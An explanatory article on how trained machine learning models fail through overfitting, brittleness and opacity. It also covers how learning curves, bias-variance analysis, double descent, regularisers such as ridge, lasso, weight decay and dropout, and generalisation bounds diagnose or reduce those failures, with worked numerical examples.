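# How machine learning models fail, and what regularisation, cross-validation and review can catch

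## What a trained model is and three ways it fails

Machine learning is a way of making a computer program from examples. People collect cases for which they have the right answer, and an algorithm, rather than a programmer, finds a rule that reproduces those answers. The result is a trained model, a function that takes an email, a loan application or an X-ray and returns a label, a score or a diagnosis.

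Trained models fail in three well-known ways. They fit chance patterns in their training examples (overfitting), they give wrong answers when inputs change in ways that shouldn't matter (brittleness), and people can't tell by inspecting them why they gave an answer (opacity). Engineers have standard remedies and tests for these failures, and further checks for wrong answers that get through anyway. Each remedy or test catches some problems and misses others, so anyone deciding whether to rely on a model needs to know which.

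### Fitting by lowering a loss

A model has a fixed form and adjustable numbers called parameters. Training means choosing the parameters. For example, *Generalization*, a set of Boston University course notes, computes sin(2πx) at ten evenly spaced points between 0 and 1 and adds a little random noise to each value. It then fits a polynomial, w₀ + w₁x + w₂x² and so on, to the ten noisy values without using the fact that they came from a sine. The weights w are the parameters. Choosing them requires a measure of how wrong a prediction is, called the loss. Here the loss is the squared difference between the predicted and observed values, and fitting means finding the weights that minimise the sum of the losses over the ten points.

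A formula gives the best weights for a polynomial in one step. Larger models have no such formula, so the training algorithm starts from arbitrary weights, works out which small change would lower the loss, makes that change, and repeats. A neural network is a function made of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds the results, and passes the sum through a fixed curve. A language model, today nearly always a very large neural network, learns to predict the next piece of a text from what came before. It writes by making that prediction repeatedly.

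Nobody needs a model for the ten training points, whose values are already on the table. What matters is the loss on cases that have yet to come up. In the notation of von Luxburg and Schölkopf (2008), in *Statistical Learning Theory*, this is

$$R(f) = E\big[\ell(X, Y, f(X))\big]$$

where X is an input, Y its right answer, f(X) the model's output, ℓ the loss, and E the average over everything the source of cases might produce. They call it the risk; "expected error" is a plainer name. When the model sorts inputs into classes and the loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, R(f) is simply the share of future cases that the model gets wrong. The training error is the same average taken over the training examples alone, and the expected error minus the training error is the generalisation gap.

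The polynomials show how much the two errors can differ. A polynomial of degree nine has ten weights, one for each point, so it passes through all ten exactly and its training error is zero. On fresh points from the same generator, though, the error in the Boston University notes is lowest at degree three. The degree-nine curve swings up and down because it fits the noise in the original ten points, and fresh points have different noise.

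Even the best possible model usually has some expected error. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf give the example of guessing a person's sex from height: if 60% of people who are 1.70 metres tall are men, the best guess for that height is wrong 40% of the time. Wrong labels in the data, such as good emails that people have marked as spam, have a similar effect. An error rate is therefore hard to interpret without some idea of the lowest error possible.

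### Independent draws from one source

Expected error is an average over a source of cases, so it has no definite value until the source is specified. *Methodology*, a set of lecture slides (Sheldon, 2014), illustrates the standard assumption with a huge bag of inputs paired with answers. The training examples came out of the bag at random, and every future case will come out of it in the same way. This assumes that all cases come from one source and that no draw affects any other.

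Sometimes both claims are reasonable. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf consider them safe for handwritten digits, where the training set holds many people's writing, but badly wrong for drug discovery. Testing a chemical compound in the laboratory is expensive, so chemists test only a few, carefully chosen compounds, which are not a random sample. Overlapping stretches of a time series violate the second claim, because neighbouring examples share most of their content.

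The Boston University notes call the assumption a "contract" that the future will look like the past, and list a new sensor, a new year and a new population as ways of breaking it. A difference between the source of the training data and the source of the data the model is used on is called distribution shift. The assumption is strong, but according to *Generalization*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, if we drop it we can say nothing about error on new cases unless we replace it with another assumption.

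### Training, validation and test data

Nobody has the whole bag, so nobody can compute the expected error. It is possible to estimate it from a sample, and there is a guarantee on how good the estimate is. For a fixed model, a loss between 0 and 1, and n independent cases, von Luxburg and Schölkopf give the bound

$$P\big(|\text{measured error} - R(f)| \ge \varepsilon\big) \le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$$

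With 1,000 cases, the chance that the measured error rate is off by five percentage points or more is at most about 1.3%. The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of cases, so halving it takes four times as many.

The bound holds only for a fixed model, meaning one whose choice did not depend on the sample used to score it. Training examples fail this condition because the algorithm picked the weights for doing well on those examples. Researchers therefore set data aside, a practice that Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, describes as the "one simple trick" the field depends on. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) adds that holding data out would hardly be necessary if theory offered usable guarantees beforehand.

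One held-out set is not enough, because people choose between models as well as fitting them. For example, they must choose the degree of the polynomial, which is a hyperparameter, before they can fit the weights. They therefore split the data into three sets. They use the training data to fit the parameters, the validation data to choose between the fitted models, and the test data to score the chosen model once. A textbook passage in Sheldon's slides recommends keeping the test data in a "vault" until the analysis is over. It gives half for training and a quarter each for validation and testing as a typical split, but warns that there is no general rule.

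A simulation in the Boston University notes shows why a test set should be used only once. An analyst has 20 data points, 14 for training and 6 for testing. The analyst fits one variant of the model after another, scores each on the 6 test points, and reports the best score so far. Because the data are artificial, the simulation can also measure each variant's error on 2,000 fresh points. Over 1,000 repetitions, the first few tests improved the model. After about five, the error on the fresh points stopped falling, but the reported error continued to fall. By twenty tests, the reported error was lower than the noise in the data, which no real model can achieve. Having only six test points exaggerates the effect, but it occurs with test sets of any size, because using a test set to choose a model turns it into a validation set.

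In practice, people do not always keep validation and test data separate. Dive into Deep Learning acknowledges that the accuracies in its experiments are really validation accuracies, and Sheldon warns that authors use the words "validation" and "test" inconsistently. A reader who sees a "test score" should ask what decisions people had already made using those data.

### Overfitting, brittleness and opacity

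A model overfits when it fits accidents of the training data in a way that raises its error on new data from the same source. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf construct an almost pure example. Inputs are numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the right label is −1 below one half and +1 from one half upwards. The model is simple enough to write in two lines. It stores every training example, then returns the stored label for any number it has stored and +1 for any other number. Its training error is zero, but it gets half of all new cases wrong, the same as tossing a coin.

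A generalisation gap alone does not prove overfitting in this sense. Dive into Deep Learning points out that the neural networks with the lowest error on new cases often do far better on their training data than on held-out data.

Brittleness is a large loss of accuracy after a change in the inputs that should not matter, or that a competent person would handle. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a small neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but no better than guessing on pictures without it, because it had learned to use the position of the shapes instead of the shapes themselves.

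The training pictures could not have ruled this out. Rules based on shape, position or the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller) all sort them correctly, and also work on new pictures from the same source. Position here is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the answer in the training data but not in general. Geirhos and colleagues describe a more serious case, a model that detected pneumonia on X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. The model had learned to identify which hospital a scan came from, for example from a metal token visible in the image, and relied heavily on how common pneumonia was at that hospital.

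A model is opaque when people cannot tell from it why it gave an output. In an example from Sheldon's slides, a postal service uses a classifier to tell 4s from 9s and pays a dollar for every mistake. Suppose the classifier is a neural network with a million weights and misreads 1% of test digits. The service should set aside about $10,000 for a million digits next year, and its accountants can calculate this without knowing how the network reads a digit. But if someone asks why the network read a particular 9 as a 4, the service may only be able to show them the million weights. *How the machine thinks*, an article on opacity in systems such as spam filters and credit scoring, distinguishes this kind of opacity from the kinds caused by corporate secrecy or a lack of technical training.

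Since the failures can occur separately, a cure for one may leave another untouched or even cause it. Preferring simple rules is a common defence against overfitting, but *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) gives an example in which it can lead to a different failure. The training set is every string of 0s and 1s up to four characters long, and the right answer is "yes" for only two of them, 01 and 0011. The natural interpretation is that a "yes" string has a run of 0s followed by an equally long run of 1s. But the rule "yes to 01 and 0011, no to everything else" is also right on every training input, and it can be shorter to write down. A learner that favours the shortest rule may well choose it, and will then get 000111 wrong. Strictly, this isn't overfitting, because the training set already contains every string its source can produce, so the error on new draws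 from that source stays at zero. The rule is also easy to read, and it fails only on longer strings.

More data may not help either. With a million more star and moon pictures in the same layout, position would still be as good a clue as before, and Geirhos and colleagues think that even very large real-world datasets usually contain many shortcuts. Changing the model can help. They note that a convolutional network could not have used this shortcut, because it applies the same pattern detectors at every position in the image. However, its weights would be about as hard to interpret as the original model's.

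Unlike the other two failures, opacity causes no wrong answers by itself, but it hides their causes. Anyone who reads the two-line memorising model can see its flaw in a minute, whereas finding the flaw in the pneumonia model took scans from other hospitals. *A Hierarchy of Limitations in Machine Learning* (2020) suggests that the failures have a common cause, arguing that people who set out to predict rather than explain get models that are sensitive to change and give no reliable insight into the system behind the data. That may describe the field correctly, but being able to read a model is different from learning something true about the world from it, as the rule about 01 and 0011 shows.

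### The errors that remain and the tools against them

Residual errors are wrong outputs that remain after training, validation and pre-release testing. They can come from any of the causes above or from noise in the data. To catch them, people add a human reviewer or an automated check after the model. An automated check is a test, rule, statistical detector or second model that flags outputs without a person's judgement.

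The detection rate of such a check is the share of real errors that it flags, and its false alarm rate is the share of sound outputs that it flags. Neither rate means much without the other, since a check that flags everything has a detection rate of 100%. Suppose a model produces 10,000 outputs, of which 200 are wrong. A check that flags 150 of the wrong outputs and 490 of the 9,800 sound ones has a detection rate of 75% and a false alarm rate of 5%. Yet fewer than one in four of the 640 flagged outputs is wrong, and the check misses 50 errors.

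The main procedures line up with the failures roughly as follows.

| Procedure | What it targets |
|---|---|
| Comparing training error with error on held-out data | Overfitting |
| Regularisation: any change to training that favours some solutions over others in order to lower the error on new data | Overfitting |
| Cross-validation: estimating error by repeatedly fitting on part of the data and scoring on the part left out | Overfitting, and poor choices between models |
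| Searching for leakage: information that reaches the model in training or selection but would be missing in use | Error estimates that are too low |
| Testing on data from another source, or on deliberately altered inputs | Brittleness |
| Looking inside the model and testing explanations of its outputs | Opacity |
| Automated checks and human review of outputs | Residual errors, whatever their cause |

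## Diagnosing overfitting

Engineers look for overfitting by plotting training error and validation error as training goes on, as the data set grows or as the model gets bigger. These trends are more informative than a single pair of readings, which is hard to interpret because even the best model one could train on the data may have a wide gap between the two errors.

### Learning curves

A learning curve plots training error and validation error against training time, the amount of training data or model size. For training time, an engineer records both errors after every epoch, which is one full pass through the training data. For the amount of data, the engineer trains the model from scratch on a tenth of the training data, then on a quarter, a half and all of it, and scores each version on the same validation data. For model size, the engineer trains a series of models, from small to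 large, with the same data and procedure. All three plots use validation data rather than test data because the engineer uses them to make choices about the model or its training.

| Errors plotted against | Pattern | Usual meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Training time | Both errors are still falling | Training stopped too early |
| Training time | Training error falls while validation error rises | Overfitting |
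| Amount of data | The errors have met at a high level | The model is too simple or the data are noisy, and more data won't help |
| Amount of data | The gap is wide and validation error is still falling | More data will probably help |
| Model size | Both errors are high for the small models | The small models are too simple |
| Model size | Validation error falls and then rises | Larger models overfit, at least up to the size that can fit every training example |

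A small change in validation error can easily be chance. With 1,000 validation cases, a rise of one percentage point is only ten more mistakes. A rise that continues for many epochs is usually real. The choice of error measure also matters, since validation loss can rise while the share of wrong answers stays flat. This can happen because many losses penalise a confident mistake more than a less confident one.

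### Bias, variance and noise

The patterns in the table come from three sources of error, and for squared error we can separate them exactly. Suppose the right answer is y = f(x) + ε, where f is the true relationship and ε is noise with mean zero and variance σ². Training on one data set gives a model f̂. Now imagine repeating the whole process with many fresh training sets of the same size, and let m(x) be the average of the resulting predictions at x. The error of one model on one new case is then

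$$y - \hat f(x) = \varepsilon + \big(f(x) - m(x)\big) + \big(m(x) - \hat f(x)\big)$$

Square both sides and average over the training sets and the noise in the new case. The cross terms vanish, because ε has mean zero and is independent of the training set, m(x) − f̂(x) averages to zero by the definition of m, and f(x) − m(x) is a constant. This leaves

$$E\big[(y - \hat f(x))^2\big] = \sigma^2 + \big(f(x) - m(x)\big)^2 + E\big[(\hat f(x) - m(x))^2\big]$$

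The terms on the right are the noise, the squared bias and the variance. Bias is error that every training set would produce, and variance is error that comes from the particular training set drawn.

The polynomials fitted to ten noisy points on a sine curve show both bias and variance. A straight line can't follow a sine, so it's wrong in much the same way whatever the noise, which is bias. The degree-nine curves have almost no bias, because their average over many fresh draws of the noise would match the sine almost exactly. But their variance is high, so the single curve a user has swings wildly.

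Textbooks inferred a trade-off from this, in which bias falls and variance rises as models grow. Error on new data should then follow a U-shaped curve, with the best model at the bottom. Splitting error into bias and variance is algebra and holds for every model, but the claim that variance keeps rising with size is empirical and turned out to be wrong for many models.

Training a model on one training set shows only its total prediction error, which combines bias, variance and noise. Measuring the variance requires retraining the model on different samples and checking how much its predictions change.

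### Networks that fit random labels

A model with zero training error can still classify most new examples correctly. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained an image network with about 1.6 million parameters and no added regularisation. They used CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 for training. The network classified every training picture correctly, and 85.75% of the test pictures. This result makes it hard to maintain what one textbook concluded from the U-shaped curve, that "a model with zero training error is overfit to the training data".

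They then replaced all the training labels with random ones and trained the same network with the same settings. It still reached 100% accuracy on the training data but scored only 9.78% on the test pictures, about what guessing gives with ten classes. Networks also fitted the training set when the researchers replaced the pictures with random pixels. On ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 classes, a network learned 95.20% of about a million random labels.

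So this network could store its entire training set, yet it still predicted well when the labels were true. Training error was zero both times, but the generalisation gap was about 14 percentage points with true labels and 90 without them. Even with true labels, networks that fit the training set perfectly can differ widely in test accuracy. A plain fully connected network also reached 100% on the training pictures but only 52.39% on the test pictures.

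The result also undercut a standard explanation of small gaps. Rademacher complexity measures how well a class of models can fit random labels, and guarantees a small gap if the class fits them badly. For networks that fit them perfectly, the measure takes its highest value and guarantees nothing about the gap. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) still treats it as a puzzle that the trained model generalises even though the class of models is not simple.

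Fitting the training data perfectly may still not have been the best choice. Training on randomly cropped copies of the pictures, a form of regularisation, raised the same network's test accuracy to 89.31%, while its training accuracy stayed at 100%. The experiment shows that zero training error is weak evidence of harm. Finding out whether another model would do better requires comparing validation errors.

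### Double descent

If a model can fit its training data perfectly and still predict well, the U-shaped curve must be incomplete. Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018) proposed in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* that it is the left part of a longer curve, which they named double descent. As the number of parameters grows, the error on new data falls, then rises to a peak near the interpolation threshold, the smallest size at which the model can fit every training example. Past that size, the training error stays at zero and the error on new data falls again.

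One experiment used 10,000 handwritten digits and a model that adds up random wave-shaped functions of the image. With 10,000 functions, just enough to fit the data perfectly, the model had no predictive ability. With more functions, it improved until it beat the best of the smaller models. Small neural networks and random forests, which average many decision trees, showed the same pattern.

The degree-nine polynomial is exactly at the threshold. Only one such curve passes through all ten points, so it has to fit all of their noise. A much larger model can fit the same points in many ways, and training often finds one of the smoother ones. Belkin and colleagues fitted ten points with 40 random features and again with 4,000. The larger fit was visibly smoother, and the overall size of its weights (scaled for the number of features) was about 159, compared with 695 for the smaller fit.

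Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Double Descent*, found double descent in larger networks for images and translation. They also replaced the parameter count with what they call effective model complexity, the largest number of training examples on which a training procedure gets close to zero training error. Test error peaks where this number roughly equals the actual number of training examples. Longer training raises effective model complexity, so a large network's test error can fall, rise and fall again during a single training run. Medium-sized networks that can barely fit the training data do better if training stops early.

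More data can increase a model's error for the same reason. Extra examples usually lower the error, but they also move the peak towards larger models, so a model that was past the peak can end up on it. Some of the translation models tested did worse with 18,000 training examples than with 4,000. All these effects were strongest when some of the labels were wrong. With clean labels the peak often flattened into a plateau, although it remained in several realistic cases.

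Later work has made double descent look less new and less important in practice. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) traces it back three decades before its modern introduction and reproduces it in a linear model. According to *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025), the effect is no longer expected when training uses early stopping, which may be why it generally doesn't appear in studies of how language models improve with size. Belkin and colleagues thought the ordinary U-shaped curve was the better guide for large data sets, estimating that a perfect fit to ImageNet may need about a billion parameters. That estimate looks too high, because a smaller network had already learned 95% of ImageNet's labels when they were scrambled. Parameter counts are a rough guide to where the threshold lies.

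When validation error rises with model size, that is a reason to try one much larger model before settling on a small one, if the budget allows.

### A worked case: minimum-norm regression

Linear regression shows where the peak comes from. In an example with n = 100 cases, each case has p features drawn independently from a standard normal distribution, and the target is a weighted sum of the features plus noise with variance 1. With fewer than 100 features, least squares has a single solution. With more than 100, infinitely many sets of weights fit the data perfectly. A common choice is the minimum-norm solution, which has the smallest sum of squared weights. Gradient descent, which lowers the loss step by step, finds this solution if all weights start at zero.

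Belkin, Hsu and Xu (2019), in *Two models of double descent for weak features*, derived the exact expected error for this setting. If the model includes every feature that matters, the variance term is

$$\frac{p}{n-p-1} \;\; (p \le n-2) \qquad\qquad \frac{n}{p-n-1} \;\; (p \ge n+2)$$

and it is infinite in between. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, gives the reason for the spike. When p is close to n, there are combinations of features that hardly vary across the 100 cases. Fitting the answers exactly means dividing by those tiny variations, which magnifies the noise. Well past the threshold, the variations are larger and the noise does less damage.

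The variance is only part of the error. With more than 100 features, the 100 cases pin down the weights in only 100 directions out of p, and the minimum-norm solution sets the rest to zero. On average, those 100 directions contain a share n/p of the squared length of the true weights. The lost share appears as squared bias:

$$r^2\left(1 - \frac{n}{p}\right)$$

where r² is the sum of the squared true weights. Below the threshold this term is zero. For a concrete case, suppose r² = 4, spread evenly over the first 50 features, and every later feature is irrelevant.

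| Features | Variance | Squared bias | Expected error above the noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.02 | 0 | 1.02 |
| 90 | 10.00 | 0 | 10.00 |
| 110 | 11.11 | 0.36 | 11.47 |
| 200 | 1.01 | 2.00 | 3.01 |
| 1,000 | 0.11 | 3.60 | 3.71 |

The error from bias and variance together is lowest at 50 features, and the second descent never comes close to that minimum. In the second descent, the error falls to about 3.01 near 200 features, then climbs towards 4, the error of a model that always predicts zero. Choosing by variance alone would favour 1,000 features.

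Sometimes the best model has more features than training cases. Belkin and colleagues work out an example with 40 training cases, little noise, and useful information spread among 100 features. When the model takes features in random order, using all 100 gives an expected squared error of about 0.67, against 1.04 for the best model with fewer features than cases, which uses none. When the most useful features come first, the best model has no more features than cases. Using more features than cases therefore helps mainly when nobody knows which features matter.

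How far this carries over to neural networks is uncertain, because networks construct their own features during training. Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*, still give a practical argument for large models. They fitted polynomials to several target functions and found that the error depended sharply on the degree below the threshold, while any degree far above it worked well. A developer who can train a model only once therefore has good reason to prefer a model far above the threshold, where the exact size matters less.

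### Benign, tempered and catastrophic overfitting

In *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic*, Mallinar, Simon and colleagues (2022) classify training methods that fit noisy labels perfectly by what happens to their error on new data as the training set grows without limit. Overfitting is benign if the error approaches the lowest possible value, and tempered if it settles above that. It is catastrophic if a classifier ends up no better than guessing, or if the squared error of a numerical prediction grows without bound.

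Nearest-neighbour classification is a simple example of tempered overfitting. It gives each new case the label of the most similar training case, so it fits its training data perfectly. If a random 10% of the training labels are wrong, the copied label will be wrong about 10% of the time, no matter how much data there is. Letting more neighbours vote as the data set grows removes this error, but the method then no longer fits every training label.

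Mallinar and colleagues found that neural networks behave similarly. They flipped some of the labels in a training set of animals and vehicles, then trained a large image network until it fit every label. The more labels they flipped, the more errors the network made on new pictures, and this remained true as the training set grew. In a test on handwritten digits, a simple network approached the lowest possible error after one epoch, but the same network trained to a perfect fit did not. Nobody can train on infinite data, so these classifications are extrapolated from finite samples, but they still give a practical reason to stop training early when the labels are noisy.

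More recent work uses "benign" more loosely. Kubo, Uda and Iida (2026), in *Deep Exploration of Epoch-wise Double Descent in Noisy Data*, trained three fully connected networks on CIFAR-10 after changing 30% of the training labels to wrong ones. For about 100 epochs, the largest network learned only the correctly labelled pictures. It then began to learn the wrong labels, and its test loss rose until about epoch 7,000 before falling again. They call the end state benign overfitting, but a falling loss doesn't show that the network was approaching the lowest possible error. Under the stricter classification, the overfitting could still be tempered.

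The comparison between the networks is more useful for diagnosis. By the end of training, all three had fitted the right and the wrong labels about equally well, but only the largest had a second fall in test loss. The smallest overfitted, even though it trained for a million epochs. An engineer could not have distinguished the networks by their final training errors.

### Memorisation of single records

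The largest of these networks had learned roughly 15,000 wrong labels, but its test loss was falling, so memorisation is different from overfitting. A model has memorised a record if its output on that record depends on the record having been in its training data. Overfitting concerns the model's average error on new cases.

Overfitting and memorisation can each occur without the other. The regression with 90 features overfits badly, which adds ten times the noise variance to its expected error on new data, but it doesn't pass exactly through any of its 100 training points. A language model could repeat a private phone number from one web page and still predict new text as well as any other model of its size.

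The generalisation gap is a poor way to detect memorisation of individual records because it is an average. One memorised record among a billion has almost no effect on the training loss. Detecting it requires testing the record itself, for example by giving the model the opening words and checking whether it supplies the rest. A stronger test compares the model's loss on the record with that of a second model trained without it, because a model can complete a common phrase without being trained on that record. If the memorised records are test questions, this leakage inflates the model's test score.

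### Data from another source

Learning curves compare a model's performance on training data with its performance on held-out data from the same source, so they can't reveal an error that both sets share. The network that told stars from moons by their position had a gap close to zero between the two. A small gap on X-rays from the pneumonia model's original hospitals would not have shown how well the model would do at a new one.

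## Choosing and setting a regulariser

When learning curves show overfitting, an engineer can collect more data, change the size of the model, or add a regulariser. A regulariser lowers the error on new data only if the solutions it favours are closer to the truth. Each regulariser is therefore based on an assumption about the solution, and it helps to know that assumption before setting the regulariser's strength.

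### A penalty worked by hand

Suppose someone has four independent observations, each with standard deviation 2, and wants to estimate the mean μ of their source. The usual estimate is the sample average ȳ. It is right on average and has variance 2²/4, so its expected squared error is 1. A squared penalty pulls the estimate m towards zero by making it minimise

$$\sum_{i=1}^{4}(y_i - m)^2 + \lambda m^2$$

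where λ is the strength of the penalty. Setting the derivative to zero gives m = 4ȳ/(4 + λ), so a penalty of 4 halves the sample average. Adding four made-up observations of zero to the data would have exactly the same effect.

Halving the estimate divides its variance by four. It also adds a bias of μ/2, which contributes μ²/4 to the expected squared error.

| True mean | Variance | Squared bias | Error with the penalty | Error without it |
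|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 1 | 1.25 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 6.25 | 6.5 | 1 |

The penalty helps if the true mean is within about 1.73 of zero and hurts otherwise. Using it amounts to guessing that the mean is close to zero. Someone who expected a mean near 5 could penalise (m − 5)² instead, which would do well in the last row and badly in the first.

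The best penalty strength is the noise variance divided by μ². That is 4 when the true mean is 1, but only 0.16 when it is 5. In the second case, even the best penalty only reduces the error from 1 to 0.96. Nobody can use this formula directly, because it requires μ, the quantity being estimated. A poorly chosen penalty does less damage as data accumulate. With 100 observations and a true mean of 5, a penalty of 4 raises the expected error from 0.04 to about 0.07.

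### Squared and absolute penalties

Ridge regression applies the squared penalty to every weight of a linear model. It minimises the sum of squared errors plus λΣwⱼ², and has the solution

$$\hat w = (X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1}X^\top y$$

where X holds the features with one row per training case, y holds the answers, and I is the identity matrix. If the training cases have a total squared variation d² along some combination of features, ridge multiplies the ordinary least-squares estimate for that combination by d²/(d² + λ). It hardly changes combinations that vary a lot and nearly removes those that barely vary. Since the barely varying ones magnify the noise near the interpolation threshold, a well-chosen λ can remove the peak of double descent in linear regression.

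Weight decay is the version for models that train step by step. Each step shrinks all the weights slightly before applying the usual correction:

$$w \leftarrow (1 - \eta\lambda)\,w - \eta\nabla L(w)$$

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the size of a step, and ∇L is the gradient of the loss. With a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 0.1, each step shrinks every weight by 0.01%. A weight whose gradient stayed at zero would lose about 63% of its value in 10,000 steps. In plain gradient descent, weight decay is the same as adding a squared penalty to the loss. The two are not exactly equivalent in AdamW, a common training algorithm for language models, because AdamW rescales the gradient separately for each weight but does not rescale the shrinkage.

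The lasso penalises absolute values, λΣ|wⱼ|. In the example with four observations, an absolute penalty of 4 moves the sample average towards zero by 0.5, and sets it to zero if it was already closer than that. Averages of 5 and 0.4 become 4.5 and 0, whereas ridge would make them 2.5 and 0.2. The lasso therefore suits problems in which a few features have large effects and the rest have none, while ridge suits problems with many small effects. The lasso also produces short models that people can read.

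If two features are strongly correlated, the lasso may keep one and drop the other, and a slightly different sample can reverse the choice, so a weight of zero doesn't prove that a feature is irrelevant. The effect of both penalties depends on the features' units. Recording a length in millimetres instead of metres makes its weight a thousand times smaller, so the penalty barely affects it. Analysts therefore normally put all features on a common scale first.

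### Early stopping, dropout and data augmentation

In early stopping, the engineer measures validation error after every epoch, saves the weights whenever the error reaches a new low, stops training when it hasn't improved for a set number of epochs, and keeps the last saved weights. To see why this resembles a penalty, suppose an algorithm estimates the mean of the four observations by starting at zero and moving a tenth of the remaining distance towards the sample average at each step. After seven steps the estimate is 52% of the sample average, so stopping there has nearly the same effect as a squared penalty of 4. The method takes little compute because one training run tries out every stopping point. However, choosing the epoch by its validation error makes that error too optimistic. Training can also stop too soon if the validation error would have fallen again later.

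Dropout switches off parts of a neural network at random. At each training step, the algorithm sets each unit's output to zero with probability p and divides the surviving outputs by 1 − p, which keeps their average unchanged. In use, all units stay on. For a linear model with squared loss, we can work out what dropping inputs does on average:

$$\Big(y - \sum_j w_j x_j\Big)^2 + \frac{p}{1-p}\sum_j w_j^2 x_j^2$$

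This is the ordinary loss plus a squared penalty that is heavier for features with large values. No such exact formula exists for deep networks, but there too the guess is that a good solution shouldn't depend heavily on any one unit.

Data augmentation trains the model on altered copies of the examples with their labels unchanged. A common method for pictures, random resized cropping, takes a random part of the picture, say 8% to 100% of its area, and stretches it to the standard size. In *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2024) trained an image network called ResNet-50 on ImageNet with different minimum crop sizes. Average accuracy was 76.79% when crops could be as small as 8% of the picture and 74.65% when they had to keep at least 60%. Augmentation relies on knowledge of the problem, because someone has to decide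 which changes don't affect the correct label, and it goes wrong when that person is mistaken.

Data augmentation may also be easier to reuse. *Further advantages of data augmentation on convolutional neural networks* (Hernández-García and König, 2019) found that networks trained with augmentation alone adapted more easily to a new architecture or amount of data, whereas weight decay and dropout needed retuning. Augmentation is therefore a sensible first choice for images. Early stopping is worth trying on almost any model that trains step by step, because it requires little extra work.

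### Soft preferences in large models

The traditional remedy for overfitting is a smaller model, such as a polynomial of lower degree. Andrew Gordon Wilson argues in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* that ruling out solutions in this way is unnecessary, and that large models generalise because they combine flexibility with a soft preference for simple solutions. His main example is a high-degree polynomial with the penalty Σγʲwⱼ², where γ is greater than 1, so higher powers are penalised more. If the data lie on a line, the line is the good fit with the smallest penalty, but the model can still use higher powers when a line doesn't fit. Wilson compared polynomials of degree 2 and degree 15 with a penalised one of degree 15 on three problems of varying complexity, and the penalised one did at least as well as the others at every training-set size. Penalising every power equally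 would reflect a different assumption, and Wilson attributes a well-known textbook result favouring intermediate degrees to that choice.

The formal part of his argument is an old result, the countable-hypothesis bound. With probability at least 1 − δ,

$$R(h) - \hat R(h) \;\le\; \Delta\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\,\log\frac{1}{\delta\,P(h)}}$$

The terms are as follows.

- h is the trained model, and R(h) is its expected error on new cases.
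- R̂(h) is its error on the n training examples, which must be independent draws from the source of the new cases.
- Δ is the range of the loss, which is 1 if the loss counts wrong labels.
- P(h) is a weight that someone gave to h before seeing the data. The weights of all possible models add up to at most 1.
- δ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails.

"Countable" means that the possible models can be listed, which is true of any models a computer can store. The proof starts from the bound for a single fixed model and allows each model h a failure probability of P(h)δ. These probabilities add up to at most δ, so with probability at least 1 − δ the bound holds for every model at once, including the one training produces.

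The bound is useful only if the trained model had a high weight. Wilson gives more weight to models with short descriptions, roughly halving it for each extra bit, so log 1/P(h) is at most about 0.69 times the model's compressed size in bits. With 50,000 training pictures, δ = 0.05 and the error rate as the loss, a model that compresses to 1,400 bits has a guaranteed generalisation gap of at most ten percentage points. Above about 144,000 bits, or 18 kilobytes, the permitted gap exceeds 100 points and the bound is useless. A network with 1.6 million parameters at 32 bits each occupies 51 million bits, so it would need very strong compression. This is sometimes achievable, and Wilson cites a 2022 result by Lotfi and colleagues that bounds the error of a network with millions of parameters on CIFAR-10 at 16.6%, with 95% probability.

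Zhang and colleagues, whose networks learned random labels, drew the opposite conclusion in 2016. They argued that nobody had found a precise measure by which such large networks are simple, and that generalisation therefore needed rethinking. In 2021 they repeated this and proposed that a good measure must distinguish a network trained on true labels from one trained on random labels. Compressed size passes this test. Fifty thousand random labels from ten classes contain about 166,000 bits of information, and a model that reproduces them all can't be smaller than that. This exceeds the limit of 144,000 bits, so the bound correctly gives no guarantee for such a model.

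Wilson seems right that a suitable measure exists and that its theory is decades old. His claim that deep learning never required rethinking is less convincing, because the earliest informative bound he cites for a neural network dates from 2017, after the challenge.

The bound also doesn't explain why training finds compressible models. Wilson notes that larger networks often end up more compressible, and calls the reason an open question. It may be partly because solutions whose weights can change slightly without raising the loss seem to take up more of the space of possible weights in larger networks. A model that we fail to compress may still predict well, since the bound is only an upper limit. Simplicity also doesn't protect a model when the source of its data changes, as the short rule about 01 and 0011 showed.

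### Weight decay when a language model repeats its data

Overfitting is a minor problem when a language model is trained on each text only once, but developers may increasingly have to repeat texts. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, cite estimates that the computing power used for training grows fourfold each year while web text grows by 3%. To study training with limited text, they restricted models to 200 million tokens (words or pieces of words) and made as many passes over them as helped.

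With the customary weight decay of 0.1, too many passes or too many parameters raised the validation loss. A model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million, even after the researchers tuned the learning rate and number of passes for each. They then tuned weight decay as well:

| Parameters | Best weight decay | Passes over the data |
|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 0.8 | 16 |
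| 300 million | 1.6 | 16 |
| 600 million | 3.2 | 8 |
| 1.4 billion | 3.2 | 8 |

With these settings, larger models were always better. Kim and colleagues fitted a curve to the four losses and estimated that an infinitely large model would reach a loss of 3.43. That estimate is shaky because the curve has three adjustable numbers and was fitted to only four points, but the improvement at the tested sizes doesn't depend on it.

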